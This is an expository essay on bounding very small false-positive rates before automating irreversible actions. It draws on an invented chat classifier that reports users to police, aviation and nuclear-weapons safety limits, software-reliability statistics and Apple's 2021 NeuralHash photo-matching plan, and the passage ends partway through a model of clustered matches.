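# Estimating very small false-positive rates before automating an irreversible decision

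## What a tail false-positive rate is and how low it must be

A false positive is a harmless input that a detector treats as harmful. Most detectors pass their findings to a person for review, so a false positive wastes a few minutes of someone's time. Some automated systems take irreversible actions without that review, such as firing an air-defence missile, shocking a heart, or reporting a person to the police. The developer of such a system needs to know how often harmless inputs will trigger it. The tolerable rate is often so low that even a large test may not produce a single false positive, and the developer then has to estimate an upper limit on the rate of an error that no one has yet observed.

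These systems commonly compute a score for each input and act when the score passes a threshold. Most harmless inputs score low. The few that pass the threshold are in the far upper end, or tail, of the distribution of harmless scores, hence the name "tail false-positive rate".

### An invented system

Suppose a company runs a chat service in which a classifier scores every message for signs that its sender is planning a killing. When a score exceeds 0.999, the service reports the sender's name and address to the police without an employee reading the message first. "Score above 0.999" is the *trigger*. A *benign input* is a message for which the report would be wrong, such as a chapter of a thriller or a pharmacology student's question about poisons. A *false positive* is a benign input that meets the trigger, and the *false-positive rate*, written f, is the share of benign inputs that are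 false positives.

*Exposure* is the number of benign inputs that the system meets in a period, and the expected number of false positives is f times the exposure. If a service receives 1 billion benign messages a day, a rate of 1 in a million per message means that it wrongly reports about 1,000 messages a day. That volume is plausible, since ChatGPT was handling 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025, according to TechRound and confirmed by OpenAI. Over ten years, the service would receive about 3.65 trillion benign messages, so a company that wants to expect fewer than one false positive in that time needs f below 1 in 3.65 trillion, or about 3 in 10 trillion. If false positives arrive independently, an expected count of exactly one still leaves a 63% chance of at least one. A 95% chance of no false positives in ten years requires a rate about twenty times lower, near 1.4 in 100 trillion.

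A false-positive rate depends on the mix of inputs. The mix a system receives in use is its *operating distribution*, which may differ from the mix in a test. Suppose one message in a thousand is crime fiction, which falsely sets off the trigger once in 10,000 messages, while everything else does so once in a billion. The overall rate is then about 1 in 10 million, and nearly all of it comes from the fiction. A test set without any fiction would give a rate of 1 in a billion, a hundred times too low, however many messages it held.

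A *best estimate* of the rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of benign inputs tested. An *upper bound* is the highest rate still compatible with the data at a stated confidence, here 95%. If a million benign messages produce no false positives, the best estimate is zero, but the upper bound is about 3 in a million, which could mean as many as 3,000 wrongful reports a day. For an irreversible action, the upper bound is the number to plan with, because the best estimate after a clean test is zero whatever the test's size.

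### Units

The same false-positive rate looks alarming or negligible depending on its unit. Suppose that 100 million people each send ten benign messages a day. A rate of one in a million per message then produces about 42 false positives per hour across the whole service. One account sends 3,650 messages a year, so at a per-message rate of f, its chance of at least one false positive in a year is 1 − (1 − f)^3650, or about 3,650 × f when f is small. At one in a million, that is about one account in 275. This calculation assumes that false positives are spread evenly across users. If they cluster among people who write thrillers, for example, fewer people are affected and each gets more false positives, but the rate per message stays the same.

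*One in a Million, Given the Accident* (Weaver, 2014) describes this problem in nuclear weapons safety. By the late 1960s, US agencies were quoting probabilities of accidental detonation without making clear whether a figure covered one weapon or all of them, or a year or a lifetime. Some agencies assumed that an accident had already happened, while others included the chance of the accident. In 1968 Carl Walske, a Defense Department official, set limits with clear units of at most 1 in a billion per weapon lifetime in normal conditions and at most 1 in a million per accident. The two limits allow the same risk for a weapon with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident in its lifetime.

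The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) converts a probability per flight into one per flight hour by dividing by the average length of a flight. It makes an exception for failures that matter only in one phase of flight, because hours in which the failure could do no harm would dilute the figure. Averaging over the whole day would likewise dilute the false-positive rate of a trigger that is live for only ten minutes a day.

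### Base rates and the false share of triggers

The false-positive rate does not depend on harmful messages. But the police officer who receives a report cares about how likely that report is to be wrong. This probability is the *false share of triggers*, and it depends heavily on how rare harmful messages are.

Let 100 messages a day be truly harmful, and let the classifier catch 90. At a false-positive rate of 1 in a million there are 1,090 triggers a day, of which 90 are correct. That is about 8%, so the false share of triggers is 92%, even though the classifier catches nine harmful messages in ten and passes over 999,999 benign ones in every million. In general, with N_h harmful and N_b benign inputs and a detection rate d, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a triggering input is harmful as

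d × N_h / (d × N_h + f × N_b).

When N_b is ten million times N_h, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless f is tiny. Neglecting this term is the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) calculates its effect for software that watches a computer network for break-ins. In the example, a small installation writes a million log records a day, and two intrusions affect ten records each. Even if the software catches every intrusion, a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 records makes a third of all alarms false. Lowering the detection rate to 70% reduces the share of correct alarms only from 66% to 58%, so better detection is a poor substitute for fewer false positives. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, Axelsson calculates that about 2% of alarms are real, so few that the person on duty will have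 stopped checking them.

For the invented service, with 90 correct triggers a day throughout, the two quantities move as follows.

| False-positive rate, per message | Expected false positives | False share of triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1,000 a day | 92% |
| 1 in 100 million | 10 a day | 10% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 a day | 1.1% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 100 days | 0.01% |
| 3 in 10 trillion | about 1 in 10 years | 0.0003% |

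At a false-positive rate of 1 in a billion, almost 99% of reports are correct, but the service still reports an innocent person every day.

Public figures about a real system often bear on the share of its flags that are false or on its false-positive rate, but not both. In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that flags images of child sexual abuse for human reviewers. *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that in early tests the classifier flagged 48% fewer images while catching the same number of abusive ones, and that its flags were twice as likely to be correct. The second figure follows from the first, since catching the same number with 52% as many flags makes each flag 1.9 times as likely to be correct. At least 48% of the flags from the system it was compared with must also have been false. Neither figure gives a false-positive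 rate, because that also depends on the number of benign images scanned.

The opposite gap appears in a case closer to the invented service, though not necessarily an automated one. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 and gave no baseline for them, as Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. Against the 2025 traffic figure, 200 referrals come to roughly one per billion prompts, so the false-positive rate would be only about 1 in a billion per prompt even if every referral was mistaken. The share of referrals that were mistaken is unknown and could be anywhere from none to all.

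### When acting is worth the risk

How large a false share is tolerable depends on what the errors cost. Let p be the probability that a particular input is harmful, given everything the system has to go on. Let L_f be the loss from acting on a benign input and L_m the loss from missing a harmful one. Acting carries an expected loss of (1 − p) × L_f, and holding back carries p × L_m. Acting is better when the former is smaller, which rearranges to

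p > L_f / (L_f + L_m).

If the two losses are equal, the system should act when the probability that a report is correct is above 50%. If a wrongful report is a hundred times worse than a missed one, it should act only above 99%. The threshold can also fall below 50%. Elkan (2001) notes in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that a bank may rationally refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

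Elkan also warns that both losses must be measured from the same baseline. In a well-known German credit dataset, a bank's cost is 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one, although refusing either leaves the bank with the same cash. Setting L_m to the full harm of a killing would be a similar mistake in the invented service. L_m should include only the harm that a report would have prevented, which is much less if the police would usually arrive too late.

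The detector as a whole does more good than harm only if f × N_b × L_f is less than d × N_h × L_m. With 90 catches a day, f must stay below 9 in 100 million if the two losses are equal, and below 9 in 10 billion if L_f is a hundred times L_m. At the original rate of 1 in a million, reporting does more good than harm only if a miss is at least eleven times as bad as a wrongful report.

The rule applies to each input, so meeting this condition on average is not enough. Suppose that 810 of the 1,090 daily triggers barely pass the threshold, and that 10 of those 810 are harmful. Triggers near the threshold are then right 1.2% of the time, compared with 29% for the other 280. The overall rate is 8%, but the company may not be justified in sending the 810 reports near the threshold.

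### What irreversibility changes

When someone can correct an error, the injured person recovers part of the loss. If L is the full loss and r is the share that correction restores, then L_f is (1 − r) × L. For a wrongful action whose full loss is ten times L_m, the threshold for acting is about 9% if appeals restore 99% of the loss and about 91% if they restore nothing, even though the detector and the injury are the same.

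Developers can easily set r too high. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that Meta's software has been deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that users can often appeal only to more AI. If the reviewing software tends to make the same mistakes as the software that deleted the account, the appeal restores little. An account deletion that is reversible in principle may therefore need a threshold closer to that of an irreversible act.

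Irreversibility also makes it hard to learn from errors in the usual way. A spam filter's first thousand errors do little harm and can be used to improve it, but a weapon's first error may be the catastrophe, and a clean record before then can mislead. The United States has never had an accidental nuclear detonation, and Weaver describes how this record made people confident in existing designs despite dozens of accidents. Safety engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for much of the weapons' engineering, concluded that too few weapons had been in accidents to estimate any meaningful probability. When they tested components in fires instead, circuit boards melted and shorted in ways that contradicted their basic assumptions.

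Instead of acting or holding back, a decision-maker can often wait and find out more. Economists call the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment *quasi-option value*, which the OECD traces to work by Arrow and Fisher and by Henry in 1974. In a practical version for medicine, *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) sets two thresholds for a physician, who withholds treatment below the lower one, treats at once above the higher one, and orders a further test in between. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for network alarms, because hackers are so rare among users that one signal may not justify a response.

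Waiting helps only if the information can arrive in time, and a miss may be irreversible too. A missile that gets through or a heart left in a fatal rhythm raises L_m, just as a wrongful shot raises L_f. Weapons designers call this the "always/never" problem. A weapon must always work on command and never otherwise, but each added safety device is another part that can fail when the command is genuine. The US Army resisted an extra safety switch on missile warheads in the late 1950s for that reason.

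### Setting a target rate

A target rate follows from a tolerable number of false positives, H, and the exposure over which they may occur. If the operator runs k separate triggers that share the same allowance equally, each needs

f ≤ H / (k × exposure).

Allowing one wrongful report in ten years gives the target rate of 3 in 10 trillion already calculated. If the company runs ten such triggers for ten kinds of crime, each can have only a tenth of that rate. The exposure should be the traffic expected over the system's life. At 2.5 billion messages a day, the target for a single trigger drops to about 1 in 10 trillion.

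Civil aviation's best-known safety limit is 1 in a billion flight hours for each system failure that could destroy an aircraft. According to the FAA, it dates from the 1960s, when British regulators were certifying Concorde. They took the chance of a severe accident to be about 1 per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of such accidents to aircraft systems, which left 1 in 10 million for all system failures. They then assumed that no more than a hundred distinct system failures could destroy an aircraft and divided the allowance equally among them. Because the tenth was a rough estimate and the hundred was a working assumption, the limit is a convenient round number, not a precise estimate. The FAA keeps it because aircraft designed under it have proved acceptably safe in service. The limits are looser for less severe failures, at 1 in 10 million where a few people might die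 or suffer serious injury and 1 in 100,000 where the worst outcome is distress or lesser injury.

No formula gives H. An early Defense Department study of accidental nuclear explosions assumed that the public would accept them about as readily as major natural disasters. According to Weaver, it recommended a maximum probability of 1 in 100,000 a year for hydrogen bombs and 1 in 125 for atomic bombs. A 1957 Sandia report built on similar work. According to an analysis published by the Federation of American Scientists, the report's criterion was that expected deaths from accidental detonations should not exceed American deaths from hurricanes, floods and earthquakes. The same analysis calls this criterion open to question. That doubt seems justified, because the risk of keeping bombs on aircraft, unlike the risk of earthquakes, is one a government chooses to take.

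A cap on harm can also conflict with the loss-based rule. If L_f is a hundred times L_m, that rule lets the invented service report nearly one innocent person a day, because ninety catches are taken to make up for it. A cap of one innocent person reported every ten years is about 3,000 times stricter. Someone who thinks it wrong to offset an innocent person's ruin against other people's safety will want the cap, but the company would probably have to raise the threshold to meet it. If daily catches then fell from 90 to 30, sixty more harmful messages a day would go unreported.

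A calculated rate that meets a well-founded target may still not be enough. The FAA does not accept a calculated probability of 1 in a billion as sufficient where relevant experience indicates that the failure can occur, and it generally wants a qualitative case as well as the calculation. By that standard, if a single thriller chapter set off the trigger during a trial, it would count against the invented service whatever rate its developers had calculated.

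## What a run of tests without a failure proves

The upper bound of 3 in a million after a million clean tests comes from a short calculation. Suppose that a developer draws n benign inputs at random from the operating distribution, that each meets the trigger with the same probability f, and that no outcome influences another. The chance of a run without a single false positive is then (1 − f)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of f at which such a run would have had only a 5% chance:

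(1 − f)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small f, ln(1 − f) is almost exactly −f, so f ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The last column of the table below applies the 95% figures to the invented service's traffic of a billion benign messages a day.

| Rate to rule out, per input | Clean tests for 95% | Clean tests for 99% | Traffic for 95% |
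|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 2,995 | 4,603 | a quarter of a second |
| 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 4 minutes |
| 1 in a billion | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion | 3 days |
| 3 in 10 trillion | 11 trillion | 17 trillion | 30 years |

As in the last row, a developer who wants to expect at most one false positive over some exposure needs a clean test three times as large as that exposure. A company that will tolerate one wrongful report in ten years therefore needs thirty years of clean traffic, even if it starts now by running the trigger on live messages with reporting switched off.

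### When the test finds a few false positives

One false positive weakens the bound without destroying it. With k false positives in n tests, the 95% upper bound is the value of f at which k or fewer would have had a 5% chance:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) × f^i × (1 − f)^(n−i) = 0.05,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n. This is the exact binomial bound, or Clopper-Pearson bound, after the statisticians who published it in 1934. With k = 0 it reduces to the earlier equation. When f is small, the solution is again a fixed number divided by n.

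| False positives seen | Upper bound | Tests needed to rule out 1 in a million | Upper bound ÷ best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 3.00 million | – |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 4.74 million | 4.7 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 6.30 million | 3.1 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10.5 million | 2.1 |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 17.0 million | 1.7 |

The first false positive raises the amount of testing needed to establish the same upper bound by 58%. As more appear, the upper bound moves closer to the best estimate, and the developer begins to measure the rate instead of only putting a ceiling on it.

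### Conditions on the tests

Engineers often apply these formulas to operating logs that do not meet the conditions. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, require that the probability of failure stay constant, that testers detect every failure, and that future inputs follow a distribution identical to the tested one. They insist on "identical" because even a small difference can matter. For example, some industrial software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The supplier's logs leave that combination out because maintenance is not ordinary use. If a new customer's data occasionally contain it, the software will fail repeatedly, even though the customer's inputs otherwise match the logs. Crime fiction can likewise cause repeated failures in the invented service.

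The tests must also be independent, but false positives tend to come in clusters. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, describe clustering with one number, λ, the probability that a failure on one test is followed by a failure on the next. If λ equals f, the tests are independent. If λ is 1, every test has the same result as the first, and the chance of a clean run is 1 − f however long the run is. For values in between, their formula implies an upper bound on f of roughly 3/(n × (1 − λ)) when f is small. Suppose that novelists send their chapters one after another, so that false positives arrive in runs averaging 100. Then λ is 0.99, and a million consecutive clean messages support a bound of about 3 in 10,000, compared with 3 in a million if the tests were independent. The company can avoid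 most of this difference by drawing its test messages at random from a large pool instead of taking them in order.

### Butler and Finelli's calculation

In 1993 two NASA engineers worked out what such formulas mean for aircraft software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a program that receives K inputs an hour and fails on each with probability f. Its chance of at least one failure in t hours is

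1 − (1 − f)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Ktf).

A flight-control program may read ten inputs a second, or 360,000 in a ten-hour flight. If its chance of failing during the flight must be at most 1 in a billion, then f, its chance of failing on each input, must be below about 2.8 in a quadrillion.

Such a program fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Testers would wait about 1.14 million years to see one failure with one unit, 114,000 years with ten units, and 114 years with ten thousand. Butler and Finelli add that a test which ends at its first failure leaves a very large risk of misjudging the system, so even these waits are too short. By the rule of three, a run without a failure must last three times as long to support the target at 95% confidence, or 3.4 million years on one unit.

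Programmers repair software as they test it. A *reliability growth model* fits a curve to the failure rates of successive versions and extends it to estimate the rate for the latest one. Butler and Finelli try this on six programs from an earlier experiment. In the first program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one repair to 0.00077 after six. The points lie near a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and the extended line passes below the target once programmers have removed 23 bugs. But the 23rd bug causes a failure only about once in 100 trillion inputs, so finding it would take 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the corresponding bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Even these figures assume that a line fitted to six points still holds at rates eleven orders of magnitude lower.

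Butler and Finelli also reject multiplying the failure rates of separately written programs to estimate how often they all fail together, because nobody can test whether the programs fail independently at such low rates.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for programs that receive few inputs in use but can be tested quickly. If a program receives K inputs an hour, its permitted probability of failure over t hours of use is P, and each test takes R hours, the expected time to the first failure in testing is R × K × t / P. At a tenth of a second per test, the 1.14 million years fall to 32 years for a program that receives one input an hour, 16 months for one input a day and 16 days for one a month. Butler and Finelli expect little from this, because the application determines how often inputs arrive, systems that receive fewer inputs usually take longer to process each one, and someone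 has to check every answer.

The exception for slow systems matters more for irreversible triggers than for flight controls. A weapon that assesses one radar track an hour counts as slow if its developers can replay realistic tracks in a tenth of a second each. The invented service is at the other extreme because it receives a billion new messages a day. Its operators can buy enough computers to score messages as fast as they like, but they cannot test on messages that nobody has written yet.

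### From a bound to a prediction

An upper bound on the false-positive rate does not give the probability that the company will get through the next ten years without a wrongful report. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, warn against treating a rate as 1 in a thousand merely because a test supports that bound at 99% confidence. The remaining 1% covers every worse rate, up to certain failure, and the test does not show how it is spread among them.

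A Bayesian calculation does give a prediction, at the price of an assumption about f before the test. Littlewood and Strigini made the best-known version in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They took a *uniform prior*, in which every value of f between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the outset. After n clean tests, Bayes' theorem turns this into a distribution with density (n + 1) × (1 − f)^n, concentrated near zero. Averaging the chance of m further clean inputs, (1 − f)^m, over that distribution gives

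(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

When the future period m is as long as the past period n without a false positive, the chance of getting through m without one is just over one half. Ten years without a false positive would therefore leave the company with about an even chance of another ten. For a 95% chance, n must be 19 times m, so the company would need 190 years without a false positive.

The uniform prior is harsh on a well-made system. It gives f only a one-in-a-million chance of being below 1 in a million before the test begins. A developer with good evidence from design and past products could reasonably start from a better position. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, take the most favourable case, in which the assessor has some confidence c that the software contains no relevant fault at all. If it does contain one, let it fail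 with probability q per use. The chance of surviving n uses is then

c + (1 − c) × (1 − q)^n,

which never falls below c, however large n becomes. They suggest that aviation certification tacitly works this way. Test flights before approval might number a thousand, while the Airbus A320 family had flown 62 million times by 2014. The test flights need only support the first few months of a small fleet, whose record then supports a longer period with more aircraft.

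Neither step transfers easily to the invented service. An engineer might prove that a short program can never fire unless someone turns a key, but nobody can prove this kind of claim about a learned classifier, because its score on an unusual chapter does not follow from any specification. When the action is irreversible, each stage of a gradual rollout puts real people at risk to gather evidence for the next stage.

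### The worst prior that fits the evidence

Most assessors can defend a few beliefs about f but not a complete prior distribution. When the data contain few or no failures, the parts of the prior they made up can determine the result. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor specifies only the beliefs they can justify and reports the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give after the test.

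Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, show that the worst prior can be surprisingly simple. Let the assessor believe with probability θ that f is at most a, and want confidence that it is at most some larger value b. After n clean tests, the worst prior puts probability θ exactly at a and the rest just above b. The good case then sits where a clean run is least likely, and the bad case where one is most likely. The resulting confidence is

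θ(1 − a)^n / [θ(1 − a)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

Suppose the company is 90% sure from earlier products that f is at most 1 in 10 million, and wants 95% confidence that it is at most 1 in a million. Under the formula, it needs about 830,000 clean messages, compared with 3 million under the rule of three. If the company is only 50% sure, it needs 3.3 million. The reduction comes entirely from the prior belief, so the company has to be able to justify the 90%.

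A single false positive is much more damaging here than in the binomial calculation. The worst prior now puts the 90% at the lowest rate that the assessor considers possible, where a false positive would be extremely unlikely. If that floor is 1 in a quadrillion, the same formula with one failure requires about 21 million messages in total. If the assessor cannot exclude a rate of exactly zero, confidence drops to zero and no amount of further testing restores it. This happens because the assessor claimed only that the trigger is probably excellent, not how excellent, and the false positive could mean that this claim was wrong.

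Salako and Muhammad (2026) apply the method to classifiers in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. They study a safety monitor that can intervene needlessly or fail to intervene, and compare an assessor who knows only that an error occurred with one who also knows its type. In one example, the monitor makes 900 billion correct decisions and then one error. The assessor who knows the type, and assumes each kind of error has a probability of at least 1 in a quadrillion, needs about 10 trillion further correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. The assessor who ignores the type needs roughly a thousandth as many, and so would be reassured far too soon. Developers should therefore log false positives separately from misses.

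In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Muhammad allow for some chance that errors cluster instead of occurring independently. Worst-case confidence then rises at first as clean tests accumulate, but later falls towards zero, because an unreliable system whose errors come in rare, dense bursts could also produce a very long clean run. A run with some scattered failures can give more confidence than a run with none, since it shows that the errors do not all arrive together.

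Evidence also loses value when conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has driven through the winter without failure and now faces summer. In its example, an assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous, yet 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. The benefit levels off as more winter scenarios are added, because the analysis assumes the worst prior consistent with the remaining 10% of doubt.

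### After a failure and a repair

No regulator would accept a dangerous fault that a test has exposed, so the developer has to repair it. Littlewood and Wright considered how much of the test must then start again for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The operator wanted to show with 99% confidence that the system failed on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, which takes 4,603 demands without a failure. The error they feared was a failure to act, but the arithmetic is the same for a false positive.

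One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the same test. Littlewood and Wright object that this ignores the earlier failure, although it looks strict because the developer also gets no credit for earlier successes. A failure on the third demand suggests poor work, and a developer who may repeat the test indefinitely will eventually pass whatever the failure rate. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 demands has a 1% chance of passing each time.

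Their alternative counts every demand and failure since the beginning and assumes that the repair changed nothing. With a uniform prior, the required total rises from 4,602 demands with no failure to 6,635 with one and 8,402 with two. If the first failure comes on demand 1,000, another 5,635 clean demands must follow, more than in the original test. If it comes on the last demand of that test, 2,033 are enough. For a trigger whose false-positive rate must stay below 1 in a million at 95% confidence, the table of binomial bounds gives the required totals. After a first false positive on the millionth message, another 3.74 million messages must pass without one.

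Littlewood and Wright prefer a stricter rule that predicts future performance. A 99% chance of completing the next 46 demands without a failure also requires 4,602 failure-free demands at first, but a single failure raises the total to 9,229. Even if the failure comes at the very end of the first test, the second test must be longer than the first. Salako and Muhammad (2025) recalculated the rule in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. They kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior assigns to three ranges of f and assumed the worst within each range. In one version, the requirement rose to 46,861 demands with no failure and 52,320 with one. Much of the apparent reduction in testing under the 1997 rule therefore came from the smooth shape of its prior, for which nobody had any evidence.

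The assumption that a repair changes nothing is the weak point. Littlewood and Wright argue that it is not too pessimistic, because faults differ in importance by several orders of magnitude and a tester cannot know how much a repair helped. They concede that a bad repair could make the system worse by any amount. This is a serious problem for a learned classifier, because retraining it on one offending chapter can change its score for every other message. In their 2026 paper, Salako and Muhammad limit their results to the periods between significant updates, and they count further training and threshold changes as significant updates.

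Raising the threshold on an unchanged classifier is a milder case. Any message that scores above the new threshold would also have scored above the old one, so the earlier clean tests still count. But a company that sets the new threshold just above the score of its one false positive should still count that false positive, because it chose the threshold to fit the test.

### The case for quantifying

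Some engineers think the impossibility results have discouraged measurement where it would be useful. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, describes a system that fails if a mechanical part C fails, or if a program A and its mechanical backup B both fail. B fails with probability 1 in 100 and C with probability 1 in 100,000. Analysts who cannot measure A often enter an absurdly low failure probability for it, which makes C appear to be the main danger. If the evidence supports only 1 in 100 for A, then A and B fail together with probability 1 in 10,000, and the engineers should work on those first. An estimate for A that is accurate to within a factor of ten is enough to correct the mistake.

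Ashmore also shows that large tests can be quick. An automated rig at the laboratory ran and checked 320 test cases a second on each processor core. At that speed, a 32-core machine needs about five minutes for the 3 million clean tests that rule out a false-positive rate of 1 in a million, and three and a half days for the 3 billion that rule out 1 in a billion. Within a day it could also try all 134 million combinations of three 8-bit numbers and three on-off flags. A developer who can test every possible input, and knows how often each one occurs in operation, can calculate the false-positive rate exactly, without a statistical bound.

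For larger programs, Ashmore suggests testing every input that calls for the safety action, if there are only a few million of them. This shows that the system acts whenever it should, but it helps less with false positives, which come from the inputs that call for no action. Those inputs are usually far more numerous. Ashmore notes that a safety case would have to deal with unnecessary actions separately.

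The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest. Butler and Finelli are concerned with failure rates below 1 in 10 million per hour in real-time software. Establishing that bound with 95% confidence takes 30 million hours of testing without a failure, or 34 years on 100 units. For a bound of 1 in a billion per hour, the same units would need 3,400 years. Ashmore accepts that millions of hours of testing are barely plausible. But 100 units could establish a bound of 1 in 100,000 per hour in about four months, so refusing to measure at that level would be hard to justify.

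The smallest rate per input that testing can establish depends on where the inputs come from. If a program can generate realistic inputs and check the answers, ordinary equipment can run enough tests to support a bound of 1 in a billion. If the inputs have to be real things people wrote or did, the limit depends on how many the developer can collect, unless there is a way to search for the dangerous ones. For the invented service, three days of live traffic without a false positive would support a bound of 1 in a billion, once someone had checked that all of the about 270 triggers in that time were correct.

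## Tests on large collections of harmless inputs

When a trigger acts on things that people write or photograph, its developer can test it on a large collection of harmless examples and count how many set it off. Apple did this in 2021 with 100 million photographs and found three false positives. From that result it derived a risk below 1 in a trillion of wrongly flagging any given account. This estimate depends not only on the measured count but also on assumptions about what people keep in their photo libraries, and later research gives reason to doubt some of those assumptions.

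### Apple's photo-matching plan

Apple wanted to find accounts on iCloud Photos, its online photo store, that held known images of child sexual abuse, and it described its design in a security review (Apple, 2021). Before uploading a photo, each phone would compute a *perceptual hash*, a short fingerprint that should stay the same when someone resizes, crops or recompresses a picture but differ between different pictures. Apple's version, NeuralHash, is 96 bits long. The phone would compare it with hashes of known abuse images from child-safety organisations such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC).

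Because of encryption, Apple could not read or even count an account's matches until there were 30. Its servers would then decrypt small copies of the matching photos and check them with a second perceptual hash, and employees would look at those that passed. If they confirmed the abuse, they would close the account and report its owner to NCMEC, which works with the police. The 1 in a trillion is therefore the risk of an account reaching human review by mistake.

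Apple never deployed the system, so there are no records from real accounts to compare with the estimate. It postponed the plan in September 2021 after widespread criticism and had dropped it by December 2022, according to TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023).

### What the two tests support

In the main test, Apple compared 100 million photographs with the hashes of NCMEC's collection. People inspected the matches and confirmed three false positives. The best estimate of the false-positive rate is 3 in 100 million per photo, and the binomial bound for three false positives, 7.75/n, gives an upper bound of about 8 in 100 million. Apple then assumed a worst case of 1 in a million, which is about 33 times the measured rate and 13 times the upper bound, although Apple described the margin as two orders of magnitude.

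The other test used about 500,000 pornographic images of adults and produced no false matches. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 6 in a million, which is six times Apple's assumed worst case. The true rate could still be 1 in a million or lower, but showing that would have taken 3 million images without a false match. The looser bound matters because legal pornography probably resembles the database more closely than holiday photos do.

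Lewis (2021), in *Revisiting First Impressions*, objects that nobody outside Apple knows what the 100 million photographs showed, and that the sample is small for a service of this size. WhatsApp users were already sending 4.5 billion photos a day in 2017, so Apple's test amounts to about half an hour of that traffic. Each hash in the database gives a photo another chance of matching by accident, so the result also depends, as Lewis notes, on the size of the database, which Apple did not disclose.

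The test was probably stricter than the plan in one respect. The final database was to include only hashes that at least two organisations in different countries had submitted independently, so it would probably have been smaller than NCMEC's full collection.

### The threshold of 30 matches

Suppose that an account holds N harmless photos, and that each has the same small probability f of a false match, independently of the others. The number of false matches then follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ = N × f, and the chance of 30 or more is

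1 − Σ (from i = 0 to 29) e^(−μ) × μ^i / i!.

This chance is below 1 in a trillion as long as μ is below about 5.8, which at Apple's assumed rate of 1 in a million corresponds to a library of about 5.8 million photos. Apple had deliberately assumed that every library was larger than the largest real one. Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning*, a post on a security blog, calls the procedure fairly reasonable as long as nobody is trying to cause false matches, and notes that the assumed library size could be calculated from the threshold. If 30 was the lowest threshold that met the target, that size was between 5.4 and 5.8 million photos. At the measured rate of 3 in 100 million, a threshold of nine would have been enough for a library of that size.

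For a more ordinary library of 100,000 photos, the sum gives the following risks.

| False-positive rate, per photo | Expected false matches | Chance of 30 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.1 | 3 × 10^−63 |
| 6 in a million | 0.6 | 5 × 10^−40 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 1 × 10^−33 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 2.5 × 10^−7 |
| 3 in 10,000 | 30 | 52% |

The weak bound from the adult images therefore hardly affects the claim. Even at a rate of 6 in a million, the risk for an account with 100,000 photos is far below Apple's limit of 1 in a trillion, and the risk stays within that limit for libraries of up to about 960,000 photos. But the risk rises quickly at higher rates. For 100,000 photos, it passes the limit at a rate of about 1 in 17,000. At 1 in 10,000, a rate less than twice as high, the risk is about 2.5 in 10 million, which is 250,000 times the limit. Among a billion accounts of this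 size, about 250 would reach human review by mistake.

A probability such as 3 × 10^−63 covers only one way the system can go wrong. If someone added a popular harmless picture to the database by mistake, everyone who had saved that picture would get a match, and 30 such pictures could cause many accounts to be flagged at once. Because the database might contain wrong entries, Apple required two organisations to submit each hash and employees to inspect the photos. The chance of such a mistake is hard to estimate but certainly much greater than 3 × 10^−63.

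### Matches that arrive together

The Poisson sum treats every photo in a library as an independent draw, although people photograph the same child, dog or living room thousands of times, often several times within a second. In a comment collected in *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021), Lewis pointed out that Apple's system removed duplicate photos but would still count the shots in a burst as different pictures. One chance resemblance could then produce several matches.

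A simple model shows how much this matters. The library still has 100,000 photos and the false-match rate is still 1 in a million per photo, but similar photos now form groups of a fixed size, and the photos in each group either all match or all fail to match.

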